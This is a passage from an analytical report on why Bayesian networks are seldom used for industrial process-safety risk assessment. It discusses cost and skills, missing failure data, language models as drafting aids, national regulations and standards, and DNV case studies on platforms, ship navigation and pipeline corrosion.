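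The probabilities behind those rankings differed a lot between the two methods. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the typical distance was 0.30 for features and 0.34 for designs, and it reached 0.89 for one design. If plants are like software projects in this respect, a shortcut might be good enough to decide which barrier to inspect first, but not to decide whether a tank meets a target of 1 in 100,000.

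### Who pays for the extra work

DNV's staff saw the cost as a commercial problem. Næss and Hanea record that the firm had built up a large stock of QRA models that consultants could reuse to produce new studies fairly quickly. Switching to networks would partly mean starting from scratch. Clients might not pay for the extra work unless they saw a matching benefit, and DNV had no clear idea where networks offered enough commercial advantage over QRA. A client who wanted a QRA only for compliance or to compare sites might see no reason to invest in a more complete model.

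The first of these objections would weaken over time, since consultants can reuse networks too, but the objection about compliance would remain. A client who only needs an acceptable document has no reason to pay more for a better estimate of how maintenance affects the alarm.

The size of the extra cost is harder to estimate. DNV's 1999 network for a North Sea platform took several weeks to develop, but the team was also running ventilation and explosion simulations during that time. Næss and Hanea suggested rebuilding some clients' existing QRAs as networks to compare the two methods, so DNV probably did not know the difference in cost either.

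Careful design limits how many numbers a network needs. DNV's blowout model had about 150 variables and 150 arrows, or an average of one parent per variable. If every variable had two states and one parent, the model would need 300 numbers, fewer than the single 486-number table above. Bolsover and Falck advise modellers to limit both the number of states and the number of arrows into each variable. They also point out that a reviewer can check each variable by looking only at that variable and its parents, although checking a whole network this way takes a while.

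Most of the cost comes at the start, after which the blowout model recalculates in a fraction of a second. That speed would be of little use to a company that revises its safety study every few years, but much more useful to a site manager who checked the model every morning, provided somebody kept its inputs up to date. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to using a network in place of a QRA than to using one for daily decisions.

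### Building a network and reading its results

Very few people at DNV had training in Bayesian networks or Bayesian statistics, and those who did were scattered across the firm. In DNV's experience, consultants with a technical background seemed to find the networks harder to grasp than QRA. Bolsover and Falck also list the unfamiliar way of thinking as a limitation, but they expect training and experience to overcome it.

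Even then, software was not the main problem. The University of Pittsburgh gave away a program called GeNIe, and some DNV researchers used another, HUGIN, but DNV had not recommended any such software to its employees. Free tools have since become easier to find. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) used pgmpy, an open-source Python library, and took their examples from bnRep, an open collection of more than 200 published networks. A beginner can now start from a working model in that collection.

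Næss and Hanea proposed a modest training programme that began with lunchtime presentations and a short course, with longer courses for people who would build the models. Engineers once had to learn LOPA too. Consultancies train people in the methods clients buy, so the shortage of modellers is probably both a cause and a result of low demand.

Operating companies may not need many modellers of their own, because a few trained consultants could serve many plants. IT Brief UK's *AI adoption in process safety rising but impact on incidents lags* (2025) reports that 55% of the 300 professionals in a Sphera survey used outside providers for process safety management, and that a third of organisations lacked the in-house expertise to use AI effectively. Skill with AI is not the same as skill with Bayesian networks, but many companies would probably get a network from a consultant too.

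The same survey points to a shrinking pool of experienced workers. That could become a bigger problem than a shortage of modellers, because a network depends on people who know how the plant behaves when staffing is short or maintenance is late.

Clients also have to be able to use the result. DNV's staff noted that clients were used to a single estimate that they could compare with an acceptance criterion. Under strong dependence, the tank's network gives a fire frequency for good maintenance that meets the target and an overall average that exceeds it.

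A client who only wants to know whether the risk meets the target must choose which of these figures to compare with it. The overall average is the natural choice for a yearly limit, but then the client has paid for detail that the decision doesn't use. The detail is useful to someone who can act on it, for instance by stopping deliveries until a maintenance backlog is cleared, but training alone won't create such a use.

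### What failure databases leave out

Generic failure databases record how often each type of equipment fails, and one of them supplied the starting rate for the ammonia plant's relief valve. Fault trees and LOPA both need one figure for each component, so an engineer can put this rate directly into a fault tree, or into a LOPA after allowing for how often staff test the valve.

A conditional probability table needs separate figures for good and poor maintenance, and an average cannot supply them. Call the tank trip's failure probability g when maintenance is good and p when it is poor. Its overall average of 0.01 implies only that

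0.9 × g + 0.1 × p = 0.01

The strong figures (0.005 and 0.055) and the weak ones (0.009 and 0.019) both satisfy this equation, but they lead to very different fire frequencies. To choose between them, an analyst needs records of each test result together with the state of maintenance at the time. As Drury and colleagues put it, the data must cover all the parents jointly and use the model's definitions of them.

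Larger tables leave less data for each line. If each of the five conditions behind the alarm response is bad a tenth of the time, independently of the others, about nine in 1,000 alarms would occur when three or more conditions were bad. Those combinations make up 16 of the table's 32 lines, so about nine alarms would have to provide the data for half the table.

Analysts can combine a few records with a prior estimate, using a standard formula:

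probability = (w × prior estimate + failures) ÷ (w + tests)

The weight w is the number of tests that the prior estimate counts as. Suppose an expert thinks the trip fails with probability 0.055 under poor maintenance, and five tests under those conditions find no failures. The new estimate is 0.044 if the expert's opinion counts as 20 tests, and 0.052 if it counts as 100. The formula avoids treating an unobserved failure as impossible, but with so few tests the estimate still depends mostly on the expert's opinion.

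Models outside process safety often rely heavily on experts too. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 59 of the 69 networks with stated sources used expert judgement, and 18 of those 59 learned nothing from data. In a review of ecosystem service models, experts contributed to 36 of 44.

Formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, can make such judgements more careful. In one version, the IDEA protocol, experts first study the question and make private estimates. They then discuss their evidence and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the results mathematically.

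Formal elicitation takes time for every number, and Drury and colleagues quote British government guidance that calls it "costly in time and resource". The guidance suggests using rougher methods first to find out which numbers are worth eliciting formally. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also reports problems with cost and a shortage of experts, and discusses language models as substitutes for experts.

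Some of the missing evidence is probably in companies' own files. A site may keep trip tests in one system, maintenance backlogs in another and staffing records in a third, and nobody has had a reason to combine them. Even combined, one site's records would contain too few failures, so companies would have to pool their data.

In the nuclear industry, by contrast, Zhang, Sohag and colleagues (2026) were able to use failure reports from American plants to study how failures start and spread in *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model*. Such reports can contain the sequence of causes, which a table of average failure rates leaves out.

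### Language models as drafters

Researchers are now using language models to draft networks, find evidence for their arrows, and estimate their probabilities. Drafting is the most advanced of these uses. *Automated Construction of Bayesian Networks of Chemical Process for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Yin, Kang and Zhao, 2026) generated a network for a catalytic cracking unit (which breaks heavy oil into lighter products) at a petrochemical company in Zhejiang, China.

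They started from the unit's HAZOP, which listed 769 risk scenarios, and chose 94 measured variables that appeared in both the HAZOP and the control system's records. A program then drew 141 links between variables where the history of one helped to predict the other. They added causes, barriers and consequences from the HAZOP to produce a network of 358 variables and 426 links, which would take a great deal of work to draw by hand.

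Yin and colleagues compared the links the program found among the 94 measured variables with a map drawn up with the help of engineers, and report an accuracy of 94.61%. But a grid of 94 variables has 8,836 cells, nearly all empty. If the accuracy is the share of matching cells, the two maps disagreed on about 476 cells, more than three times the number of links the program found, and a map with no links would have scored between 93% and 96%.

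The probabilities came from familiar sources. A HAZOP panel had judged those for causes and consequences. Those for barriers came from the plant's reliability reports or from OREDA, a Norwegian failure database. A language model matched each barrier to an entry in these sources by measuring how similar the phrases were. More than 80% of the matches were correct, but the sources had no precise figure for some barriers.

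Yin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the network can later learn from operating data. But the unit is fairly new and has had no severe accident, so those data contain little about the worst outcomes. They tested the network on an unplanned shutdown, and it identified the same causes as the plant's own investigation. This check is more realistic than those in many papers, but it tests the diagnosis of a shutdown rather than the estimated probability of a fire.

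Without human help, language models do worse at the hazard study itself. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, 2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models generated made sense, and that the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a HAZOP that people had already done. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) gives the model a larger role. A specialised language model analyses how the system's functions affect one another, and the researchers then convert this analysis into a Bayesian network and check it against recent battery accidents.

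Language models can also search the literature for evidence that one factor affects another. In *LLM-Based Extraction of Causal Relationships among Organizational Factors* (Cheng, Doberstein and Mosleh, 2026), experts chose 38 links, such as the effect of training on knowledge. GPT-5-mini then searched 266 publications for evidence of these links and returned 1,538 passages, with at least one for every link. A reviewer can look up the passages behind a link, which is harder when the link rests only on an expert's judgement.

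About 96% of the passages carried one of the 38 labels, but this figure measures whether the model followed instructions, not whether the passages support the links. Some passages were irrelevant, and the researchers also found fabrication. They warn against putting the passage counts into probability tables. For example, the effect of training on knowledge appeared 106 times, but that count doesn't measure how much less a badly trained person knows, and several publications may repeat the same original study. In further work, the team is extracting passages on how a poor state of one factor affects another, which is closer to the information a probability table requires.

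Nafar and colleagues gave language models the diagrams of 80 published networks, asked for the probabilities in every table, and compared the answers with the published ones. Most of the models did better than a uniform guess, which gives every state the same probability. When the models' estimates were used as priors and combined with three simulated observations, the results were closer to the published tables than those from 30 observations alone.

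A uniform guess is easy to beat for rare failures. If a trip fails 1% of the time, a uniform guess is 50%, so a model's estimate of 10% would score far better and still be ten times too high. Among the networks with variables of four or more states, the models failed only on the one about dust explosions in industrial plants. Nafar and colleagues caution that beating a uniform guess does not qualify a model for safety-critical work such as industrial engineering. They also could not rule out that the published networks were in the models' training data.

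The models tested, such as GPT-4o, were from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable and may well do better. But the published tables are a weak standard for judging them, because the numbers in many networks come from experts, who may have been guessing.

*Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), a healthcare paper, proposes having a language model answer thousands of survey questions in the role of different people. This is cheap, but the answers are not independent opinions because they all come from one model, and none comes from someone who has worked at the plant.

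Language models might help more with data, by reading records that companies already hold. Parham (2026), in *Safety System Complexity*, describes a system that links plant drawings, equipment registers, hazard analyses, change records and incident reports, and flags inconsistencies between them. A similar system could match each trip test to the maintenance backlog on that date, to produce the joint records needed to fill in a conditional probability table. Companies would still have to run it at many sites and share the results.

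## What regulators and standards require and accept

The fourth explanation for the gap between research and practice is that rules, contracts and the wish to compare sites keep the older methods in use. Even an operating company with good records and a finished Bayesian network might leave the network out of its safety report, the document in which it shows a regulator that it has its major hazards under control. A law might require a particular calculation, a client might order the same kind of study as last time, or an inspector might have nothing to compare the network with.

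If the law were the main obstacle, legal texts ought to exclude the networks. Most of those in force in 2026 leave room for them:

| Text | Kind of rule | What it fixes | Where a Bayesian network could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rules on building near hazardous sites | Prescribes a calculation | The software and the manual | Only outside the official calculation |
| US process safety rule | Names methods, admits equivalents | Six methods for hazard studies | As an equivalent that the company must justify |
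| California refinery rule | Names methods, admits equivalents | The same six, plus LOPA for safeguards | In place of LOPA, if "equally effective" |
| NORSOK Z-013, offshore Norway | Names a method, admits equivalents | A formal QRA | Inside the QRA |
| British major-hazard law | Sets a goal | "All measures necessary" | Wherever it supports the company's argument |
| French rules on hazard studies | Leaves the method open | Five probability classes for the result | In working out the class |
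| IEC 61511, the standard for automatic trips | Leaves the method open | A reliability grade for each trip | In working out the grade |

### Lists that admit equivalents

The main US rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to study each hazardous process with at least one of six methods: what-if questions, checklists, a combination of the two, HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, or fault trees. The company may instead use "an appropriate equivalent methodology".

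The list omits Bayesian networks, but it also omits LOPA and bow-ties. Engineers have still performed millions of LOPAs, so a method can become routine without being listed. LOPA had the advantage of not having to replace another method, because a team does its HAZOP to satisfy the rule and then uses LOPA on the harder scenarios. Teams could add a Bayesian network in the same way. A company that wanted to use a network to satisfy the rule itself would have a fairly simple case for equivalence, because fault trees are on the list and a network converted from a fault tree gives the same probabilities.

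However, the rule gives companies little reason to make that case. It requires only "a qualitative evaluation" of what could happen to employees if controls fail, so a company can comply without calculating any probability. It also requires an update only every five years, so a network's speed doesn't help with compliance. The rule doesn't apply to drilling oil and gas wells, or to most flammable liquids stored unrefrigerated at atmospheric pressure. It normally wouldn't cover the invented petrol tank or the blowouts that several researchers have modelled, so it doesn't explain why American companies don't use networks for those hazards.

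In 1995 Sandoz Agro asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, to approve an unlisted method, the Zurich Hazard Analysis. Miles (1995), who directed OSHA's compliance programmes, neither approved nor rejected it, but replied that the employer had to judge whether a method was equivalent, and would comply as long as the method met the rest of the rule and achieved its purpose. Companies can therefore use an unlisted method, but they have no assurance in advance that OSHA will accept it. A company that relied on a Bayesian network might have to defend that choice after an accident, whereas one that used HAZOP could show that its method is listed. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, has the same list and the same clause on equivalent methods.

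California is stricter with refineries. *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, from the California Department of Industrial Relations, allows an alternative to the six methods only if it is "recognized by engineering organizations or governmental agencies", so a company's own judgement that a method is suitable isn't enough. For every scenario that could cause a major incident, the company must also analyse its safeguards using a method "such as Layer of Protection Analysis, or an equally effective method".

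In that analysis, the company has to work out how effective the safeguards are individually and in combination, a task that suits a network well. In the tank example, the alarm response alone cuts the frequency of spills by a factor of 10 and the trip alone by a factor of 100. LOPA multiplies the two to get 1,000. If both depend strongly on maintenance, the true combined factor is 1 ÷ 0.00325, or about 308.

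The data requirement is easier to meet with LOPA than with a Bayesian network. The company must base each safeguard's effect on the site's own failure rates or, if it has none, on industry rates "for each device, system or human factor". LOPA needs one such rate per safeguard. A network also needs the rate at which staff miss an alarm when maintenance is poor, and an expert's estimate of that is neither site data nor industry data.

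California also requires protection layers to be independent, which it defines as a failure in one not affecting how another functions. The tank's alarm and trip arguably meet that definition even if their failures are strongly dependent, because a failed trip does not make anyone miss an alarm. But poor maintenance makes both more likely to fail, so a refinery could meet the definition, multiply the two failure probabilities and still overstate its protection threefold.

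The oil industry sued over the California rule in 2019. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state agreed in a 2024 settlement to propose changes to several definitions, the analysis of which hazard controls to prefer, and employee participation. CalEPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) covers the same topics for the state's parallel refinery programme. The LOPA clause is not among these topics. This may mean that refineries did not find it very burdensome, although a settlement only shows what both sides could agree to change.

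### Fixed calculations and fixed classes

Dutch law gives analysts the least choice of method. Authorities use calculated risk to decide how close to a hazardous site people may build, and analysts must calculate that risk with a prescribed program, Safeti-NL, and an official manual that supplies standard failure frequencies. A company can build a Bayesian network for its own purposes, but it can't submit the network in place of the prescribed calculation.

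Strict rules make sense for this decision because risk estimates can vary widely between analysts. In the ASSURANCE exercise, the teams' high-risk zones around the same ammonia store differed about tenfold in radius. If a landowner's right to build depended on such a calculation, it would depend on which consultant had been hired. By prescribing the software and the frequencies, the Dutch remove much of that variation, though the results can still be wrong. Their approach is fairer to applicants but less sensitive to the actual plant, because standard frequencies ignore how well a site maintains its equipment.

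French law instead specifies how companies must express an accident's probability. A ministerial order of September 2005 divides accidents into five probability classes, from A (most likely) to E (least likely), with boundaries at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Companies may use qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative methods to assign an accident to a class, so they could use a Bayesian network.

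Even with classes this broad, strong dependence between barriers would often change an accident's frequency class. The middle classes each span a factor of ten, and the tank's strong dependence raises the frequency by a factor of 3.25, which is about half the width of a class on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 3.25 = 0.51). If accident frequencies were spread evenly along that scale, correcting for the dependence would move about half of them into the next class. The weak dependence, a factor of 1.09, would move only about 4%.

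### A British goal and the argument for meeting it

In Britain the main law is *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, usually called COMAH. It lists "accidental risks analysis" among the minimum contents of a safety report but does not prescribe a method. The company's central duty is to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, and HSE treats this as the same test as ALARP.

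HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* reduced the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done it? The company must adopt a reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For members of the public, the test matters most when the yearly risk of death is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Above that range, the company must act almost regardless of cost.

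A network could change the result of this test. Suppose a fire at the invented tank would kill five people, and a trip ten times as reliable would prevent 90% of fires. HSE valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Using the LOPA frequency, the better trip would bring a benefit over 25 years of

0.9 × 0.00001 × 5 × £1.65 million × 25 = about £1,900

The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, the company would have to spend up to about £19,000. If the alarm and the trip depend strongly on maintenance, the fire frequency is 3.25 times higher and the limit rises to about £60,000. A better trip costing £40,000 would then be optional according to the LOPA and compulsory according to the network. (This leaves out the damage and clean-up costs that the company would also avoid, and assumes that poor maintenance would affect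 the better trip in the same proportion.)

A real petrol tank might never need that calculation. HSE first expects a company to follow established good practice, whatever its risk estimate, and industry guidance since Buncefield covers overfill protection at length. Such calculations are used mainly for measures that go beyond good practice.

HSE's instructions to its own staff leave the choice of method equally open. Its *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids was written for the 1999 version of the regulations, but HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* still lists it. The guide reminds assessors that the regulations "do not call for QRA" and predicts that most companies will rely on good practice and recognised standards, though more dangerous sites need more quantification. When a company compares the likelihood of similar accidents, assessors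 "should not insist on a particular approach", provided the argument is robust. After Buncefield, HSE referred assessors to separate advice for petrol.

A network could help with some of the weaknesses that HSE tells assessors to look for. Safety reports often omit the possibility that equipment fails and a person makes a mistake at the same time, as happens at the tank when poor maintenance undermines both the trip and the alarm. Assessors also look for signs that a company uses risk assessment routinely, and give less weight to an accident analysis that a consultant may have produced for the occasion. A network would be good evidence of routine use if the site manager consulted it every morning, but not if the company bought it for its safety report.

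The instructions on data are more restrictive. A company that takes a failure rate from the literature without checking whether it fits the site is unlikely to satisfy the assessor, and any data it collects itself must be "statistically robust". If a fault tree contains a figure for human error, the assessor should check that the final result is not sensitive to it.

The tank's network would be hard to check in that way. If an expert replaces the strong figures for the alarm response (0.05 and 0.55) with the weak ones (0.09 and 0.19) and leaves the trip alone, staff still miss one alarm in ten on average, but the fire frequency falls from 3.25 to 1.45 per 100,000 years. LOPA is also sensitive to its human error figure, since doubling the figure doubles the result, but anyone can see that from the row of numbers. To see the effect of the network's figures, someone has to change them and run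 the model again.

Norwegian offshore rules call for more calculation. According to Næss and Hanea, NORSOK Z-013 requires a formal QRA for offshore installations. The Norwegian petroleum industry develops the NORSOK standards itself, and companies may depart from them if they can show that another solution is as good. Næss and Hanea weren't sure that a Bayesian network could replace a whole QRA. They thought finding out might take a large research project, which might conclude that the existing method was sufficient.

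Their more modest proposal was to begin with the probabilities that QRAs handle worst, which analysts estimate very roughly and record in a register of assumptions. A small network could supply better values for these. The company would still submit a QRA, which is familiar to the regulator, and no rule would have to change.

### The international standards

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) treat Bayesian networks differently. IEC 61511 covers automatic trips and similar safety systems in the process industries. It requires companies to decide how much each system must reduce the risk, but lets them choose the method. It has annexes on several methods, including LOPA, but none on Bayesian networks. IEC 31010, a general catalogue of risk assessment techniques, describes Bayesian networks alongside bow-ties, LOPA and fault trees.

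A Californian refinery that needed a method "recognized by engineering organizations" could therefore cite IEC 31010 to justify using a Bayesian network. But a team building one has only a description of the technique, and must work out for itself most of the questions that existing guidance answers for LOPA. A team using LOPA on a fuel tank has a textbook, published failure probabilities, rules on which barriers it may count, and more than 40 pages of guidance on that type of tank.

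LOPA also produces the reliability grade that a company following IEC 61511 needs for each trip. No comparable rule requires companies to calculate the probability that two barriers will fail together because of poor maintenance, or to compare this week's risk with last week's, so any company that does either is doing it voluntarily.

### How guidance becomes the default

Even where the law leaves the choice of method open, a published method is easier to justify. HSE tells assessors that companies may rely on published guidance, but that a company using its own unpublished standards has to show that they are fit for purpose. Contracts may have a similar effect. If a client has asked for a QRA to satisfy a regulator, a consultant who delivers a Bayesian network instead would have to persuade both the client and the regulator to accept it.

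British companies have asked for more of this guidance. In *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, Neilson and Nicholls (2025) report that trade associations approached HSE in 2020 to find out what it expected of a risk assessment. Neilson was HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment and Nicholls ran RAS, a consultancy. They say that gaps in the guidance had led some companies to misread HSE's expectations and adopt inappropriate approaches.

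One dispute was over whether companies could divide the highest risk to any person on site by the number of shifts or teams, as some proposed, because each person is there only part of the time. With five teams, the reported risk would fall by a factor of five without any change to the plant. This counts people's absence twice if the original figure already allowed for it; otherwise it may be a fair correction. Either way, the division changes the result more than the strong dependence between the tank's barriers does, and an inspector comparing two sites would need to know which of them had done it.

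A working group of companies, consultants and regulators has drafted a guideline to settle such questions, under the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF). It is intended as "a common agreed reference" for everyone involved. In November 2025, the industry network CATCH (2025) reported that the draft was open for comment and was meant to help more than 700 British businesses apply the same principles. ESR Technology, a consultancy that has helped test the draft at working sites, still described the guideline as forthcoming in 2026.

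The guideline workflow that Neilson and Nicholls present would allow a Bayesian network on the left-hand side of the bow-tie, where shared maintenance matters most for the tank. On that side, the company selects an "appropriate & proportionate modelling technique", which could be a network, to estimate how often a hazardous substance escapes. It then draws an event tree to work out what happens next.

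*New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, an article by RAS in Chemical Industry Journal, predicts that the regulator will expect companies to meet the guideline once it is out. RAS sells help with meeting it and so has an interest in saying this, but the prediction is consistent with how HSE already treats published guidance. Worked examples can have a similar influence. Guidance on "all measures necessary" from SEPA, Scotland's environmental regulator, includes a bow-tie for an overfilled tank and some simple event trees, and a company with a tank to assess will probably start by copying them.

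### Why regulators may want uniform methods

Inspectorates may have few people with the skills to check an unusual model. Oregon OSHA lets inspectors with little experience of chemical plants check some parts of the process safety rule, such as training and contractors, but expects a stronger background for the rest. An inspector who has learned LOPA can review any company's LOPA without learning a new method. To review a network like DNV's blowout model, the same inspector would have to understand conditional probability and work through about 150 tables.

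In Britain, HSE charges companies by the hour for its work on COMAH sites and offshore safety, and it raised its rates from 1 April (HSE, 2026). A Bayesian network that took longer to assess than a LOPA would therefore add to the company's bill as well as the regulator's workload.

Equal treatment is another concern. Næss and Hanea describe an old objection to Bayesian methods: two analysts with different initial opinions can look at the same data and reach different conclusions. A regulator who made one company buy a better trip, but not its neighbour, would want to be sure that the plants differed and not just the experts each company consulted.

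Established methods do not give comparable results either, which weakens this argument from comparability. The ASSURANCE teams used conventional methods, and their results still often differed widely after the organisers had given them common assumptions. The Dutch get closer to uniform results because they prescribe the inputs too, and a regulator could do that with a Bayesian network by publishing a standard diagram and standard tables. Comparability is really an argument against each company building its own network, which is how nearly all the published ones were made.

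Not all regulators want uniformity. HSE tells its assessors that "consistency does not mean uniformity" and that they should take a similar approach in similar circumstances. After studying the cluster of hazardous sites at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, HSE warned against automatically applying its judgement of acceptable risk there to other places.

### How much support a probability table needs

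Ahmed, the Sellafield safety assessor who recommended Bayesian networks as an aid to QRA, would set different standards of evidence for different uses. Ahmed's case study is a plant that mixes magnesium hydroxide sludge with cement grout and must then tip the mixture into a drum. With invented inputs, the network gave a 78% chance that the mixture would come out of the vessel. When Ahmed entered values from earlier trials, the network's ratio of water to solids agreed well with the measured ratio. That ratio is an intermediate quantity that the network calculates from equations, so the comparison did not test the 78% itself.

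Ahmed thinks expert judgement may be good enough for a question like this, about whether a process will run smoothly. But a safety case (the nuclear industry's equivalent of a safety report) for a serious hazard such as a hydrogen explosion would need high confidence in the conditional probability tables, for example from experiments.

A simpler example in the same article, about hydrogen in sealed pipes, helps to show why. One pipe in 1,000 has exploded, and tests find hydrogen in 5% of pipes. If an explosion always involves hydrogen, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explosion in a pipe known to contain it:

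1 × 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02

Finding hydrogen therefore raises the probability from 0.1% to 2%. But the 0.1% comes from a single explosion in 1,000 pipes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, which would put the updated probability between 0.05% and 11%. That range could be acceptable for planning routine checks, but it is too wide to demonstrate that the risk is ALARP.

Ahmed works for a company that has to satisfy a nuclear regulator, so this is an informed opinion about what a safety case needs, not an official rule. It carries some weight because it comes from an advocate of the method. LOPA also uses figures that are rarely backed by experiments, such as the 0.1 that teams customarily enter for a missed alarm. But HSE's reviewers objected when companies copied such figures without justifying them, and an assessor can compare a 0.1 with published values. No published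 values exist for the 0.55 that applies when maintenance is poor, so the same standard of evidence is harder to meet with a network.

### An obstacle met or an obstacle expected

Legal texts show what a company may submit, but not how an inspector would react to it. The best evidence of that would be regulators' decisions on safety reports that relied on Bayesian networks. Without such decisions to go on, the regulatory obstacle may be one that companies expect but have not met.

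The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) allows an Irish inspector to ask for more information when a report does not meet the criteria, or to reject it and require a new one if the faults are serious enough. A company with a deadline might well choose the method least likely to prompt questions. In Britain, it could challenge an adverse decision through HSE's procedure, but most companies would presumably prefer to avoid that. A regulator's unfamiliarity with a method does not necessarily rule it out, though. DNV's Bayesian-network studies of ship navigation went to the International Maritime Organization.

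The fourth explanation can also be tested without any regulator's files. If rules were the main obstacle, companies should use Bayesian networks freely for decisions where no regulator prescribes a method. For example, a site manager usually has no prescribed method for deciding whether to keep filling a tank this week while its trip is out of order, and could consult a network without including it in the safety report. Yet evidence from the mid-2010s suggests that the networks were rare for such decisions too. Although rules and guidance can explain why a company would submit a LOPA or a QRA, they can't explain why it would have no network for its own use.

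## Where Bayesian networks were used, and where they were dropped

A few companies had a Bayesian network for their own decisions, or at least commissioned one. DNV, the consultancy that searched its own staff for users, built the networks in five of the seven cases, so the sample is skewed towards its work. Most accounts of how well the networks worked also come from the people who built them. The cases can still be used to test the four explanations against real decisions, in which published models were seldom used.

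### Explosion protection on a North Sea platform

In 1999 the oil company Elf had to choose how to protect a North Sea platform against gas explosions. A workshop had already picked some measures to carry out at once and rejected others. That left 40 combinations of a better gas detection system, several ventilation changes and several ways of strengthening the blast walls.

DNV compared them with an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of variable, for decisions and for costs. For each combination, such a diagram can calculate

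expected cost = cost of the modifications + sum of (probability of each outcome × cost of that outcome)

The costs included a value for lives lost, so that the team could weigh safety against expense in one sum.

Næss and Hanea describe 61 ordinary variables, covering the sequence from a gas leak through ignition, explosion and the failure of walls to evacuation by lifeboat. Some had as many as 13 states, to cover the full range of wind speeds and blast pressures. The team took wind data from weather records and estimated ventilation and blast pressures with simulations. Elf's structural engineers helped to estimate when a wall would fail. Nobody was sure how best to model ignition, so the team included more than one approach and asked experts how likely each was to be right. The team left out jet fires.

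The model was crude in places, but it suited the decision. Better ventilation changes the size of the gas cloud, which changes the pressure on the walls, so the team could not judge the options one at a time. A conventional QRA team would have had to repeat much of its calculation for each combination. The work took several weeks, and an Elf employee co-wrote a conference paper about it, which suggests the client was reasonably satisfied. Næss and Hanea do not report which combination Elf chose, or any later use of the network. A platform's owner seldom redesigns its blast walls, so the lack of a reported second use doesn't mean the network failed.

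### Electronic charts for the world's ships

DNV's studies of ship navigation supported a much bigger decision, about which safety measures the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, could require. After an EU-funded project on high-speed craft that began in 2002, DNV studied the navigation of large passenger ships with the Norwegian maritime authority, the country's shipowners' association and Kongsberg Maritime, a supplier of ship systems. Norway submitted the results to the IMO in March 2005.

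The team chose a Bayesian network because there had been few cruise ship accidents. Risk analysts built it and navigation experts reviewed it. They used accident statistics only as a rough check, arguing that a type of accident missing from the database could still happen. In a follow-up study, DNV extended the network to other types of ship and assessed whether electronic chart displays were worth their cost.

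In 2009 the IMO made these displays compulsory for passenger ships and many larger cargo ships, in stages from 2012. This network came closer to a binding public decision than any other described here, but its influence on that decision is unclear because delegates also had other evidence and national interests to consider.

The case is evidence that regulators will consider a Bayesian network. It also shows how a developer can spread the cost of building one over thousands of similar ships, since one rule applies to them all.

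### Corrosion in pipelines

DNV's most widely used network, MARV (Multi-Analytic Risk Visualization), forecasts damage to pipelines, mainly from corrosion, and maps the probability of failure along a pipeline. It helps a pipeline company decide when to inspect and what data to collect first. In-line inspection, which sends an instrument through the pipe to measure metal loss, is expensive, and some pipelines can't accommodate the instrument.

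For corrosion on the outside of a pipe, the network connects the soil, the pipe's coating and its cathodic protection (an electric current that slows rusting) to the depth of the damage. DNV GL (2013) described a cycle of predicting the damage with the network, inspecting the pipe, using the results to correct the estimated corrosion rate, and using the corrected rate to decide when to inspect again.

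By October 2013 the MARV team had completed projects with Kuwait Oil Company and with Zakum Development Company in the United Arab Emirates. Næss and Hanea, who were reporting on their own firm's product, call the Kuwaiti results "right on target" and say that inspection data validated the Emirati ones, but they give no figures. The Kuwaiti engineers wanted to publish the results jointly, and Zakum was discussing further work.

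DNV GL staff describe a better test in an article for Hart Energy. In 2010 the team had to predict the size of the flaws in a corroded and eroded pipeline from data collected in 2004, without seeing the 2010 inspection. The prediction "compared well" with the inspection results. None of the five academic models examined earlier had passed a blind test like this. In another project with incomplete data, the team called the agreement only "tolerable".

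The article reports successful pilots on 35 pipelines and quotes two satisfied clients in China, one of whom says the company's decisions had improved considerably. These are users' own accounts, but the developer selected them. Venas and Ayello, who also worked at DNV GL, reported very good results with several clients in *MARV Multi-Analytic Risk Visualization tool*.

### The Californian trial

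The fullest account of MARV comes from a trial funded by the California Energy Commission, a state agency. Southern California Gas Company chose two threats, external corrosion and damage by people digging near the pipe, and supplied confidential data on two pipelines. Ayello, Sridhar and colleagues (2018) present the trial as a successful demonstration in *Demonstration of a Multianalytic Risk Management Tool for the California Pipeline Industry*. They worked for DNV GL and its partner, the University of California, Los Angeles.

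The team used a hypothetical pipe segment to show how the network could save money. With little data, the network predicted a median corrosion depth of 0.23 inches in 2024, within a range 0.36 inches wide. The team then assumed that the company had learned the type and age of the coating and the history of the cathodic protection, and had later determined the protective voltage. The median fell to 0.14 inches and the range narrowed to 0.20 inches. The predicted date by which the corrosion might reach a dangerous depth was about five years later with the first set of data, and more than five years later still with the second. If the rules allowed it, the company could postpone an inspection and spend the money elsewhere.

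The assumed voltage was favourable, though, and an unfavourable reading could have brought the date forward. The company would have learned something useful from either reading, but only a favourable one would have saved it an inspection.

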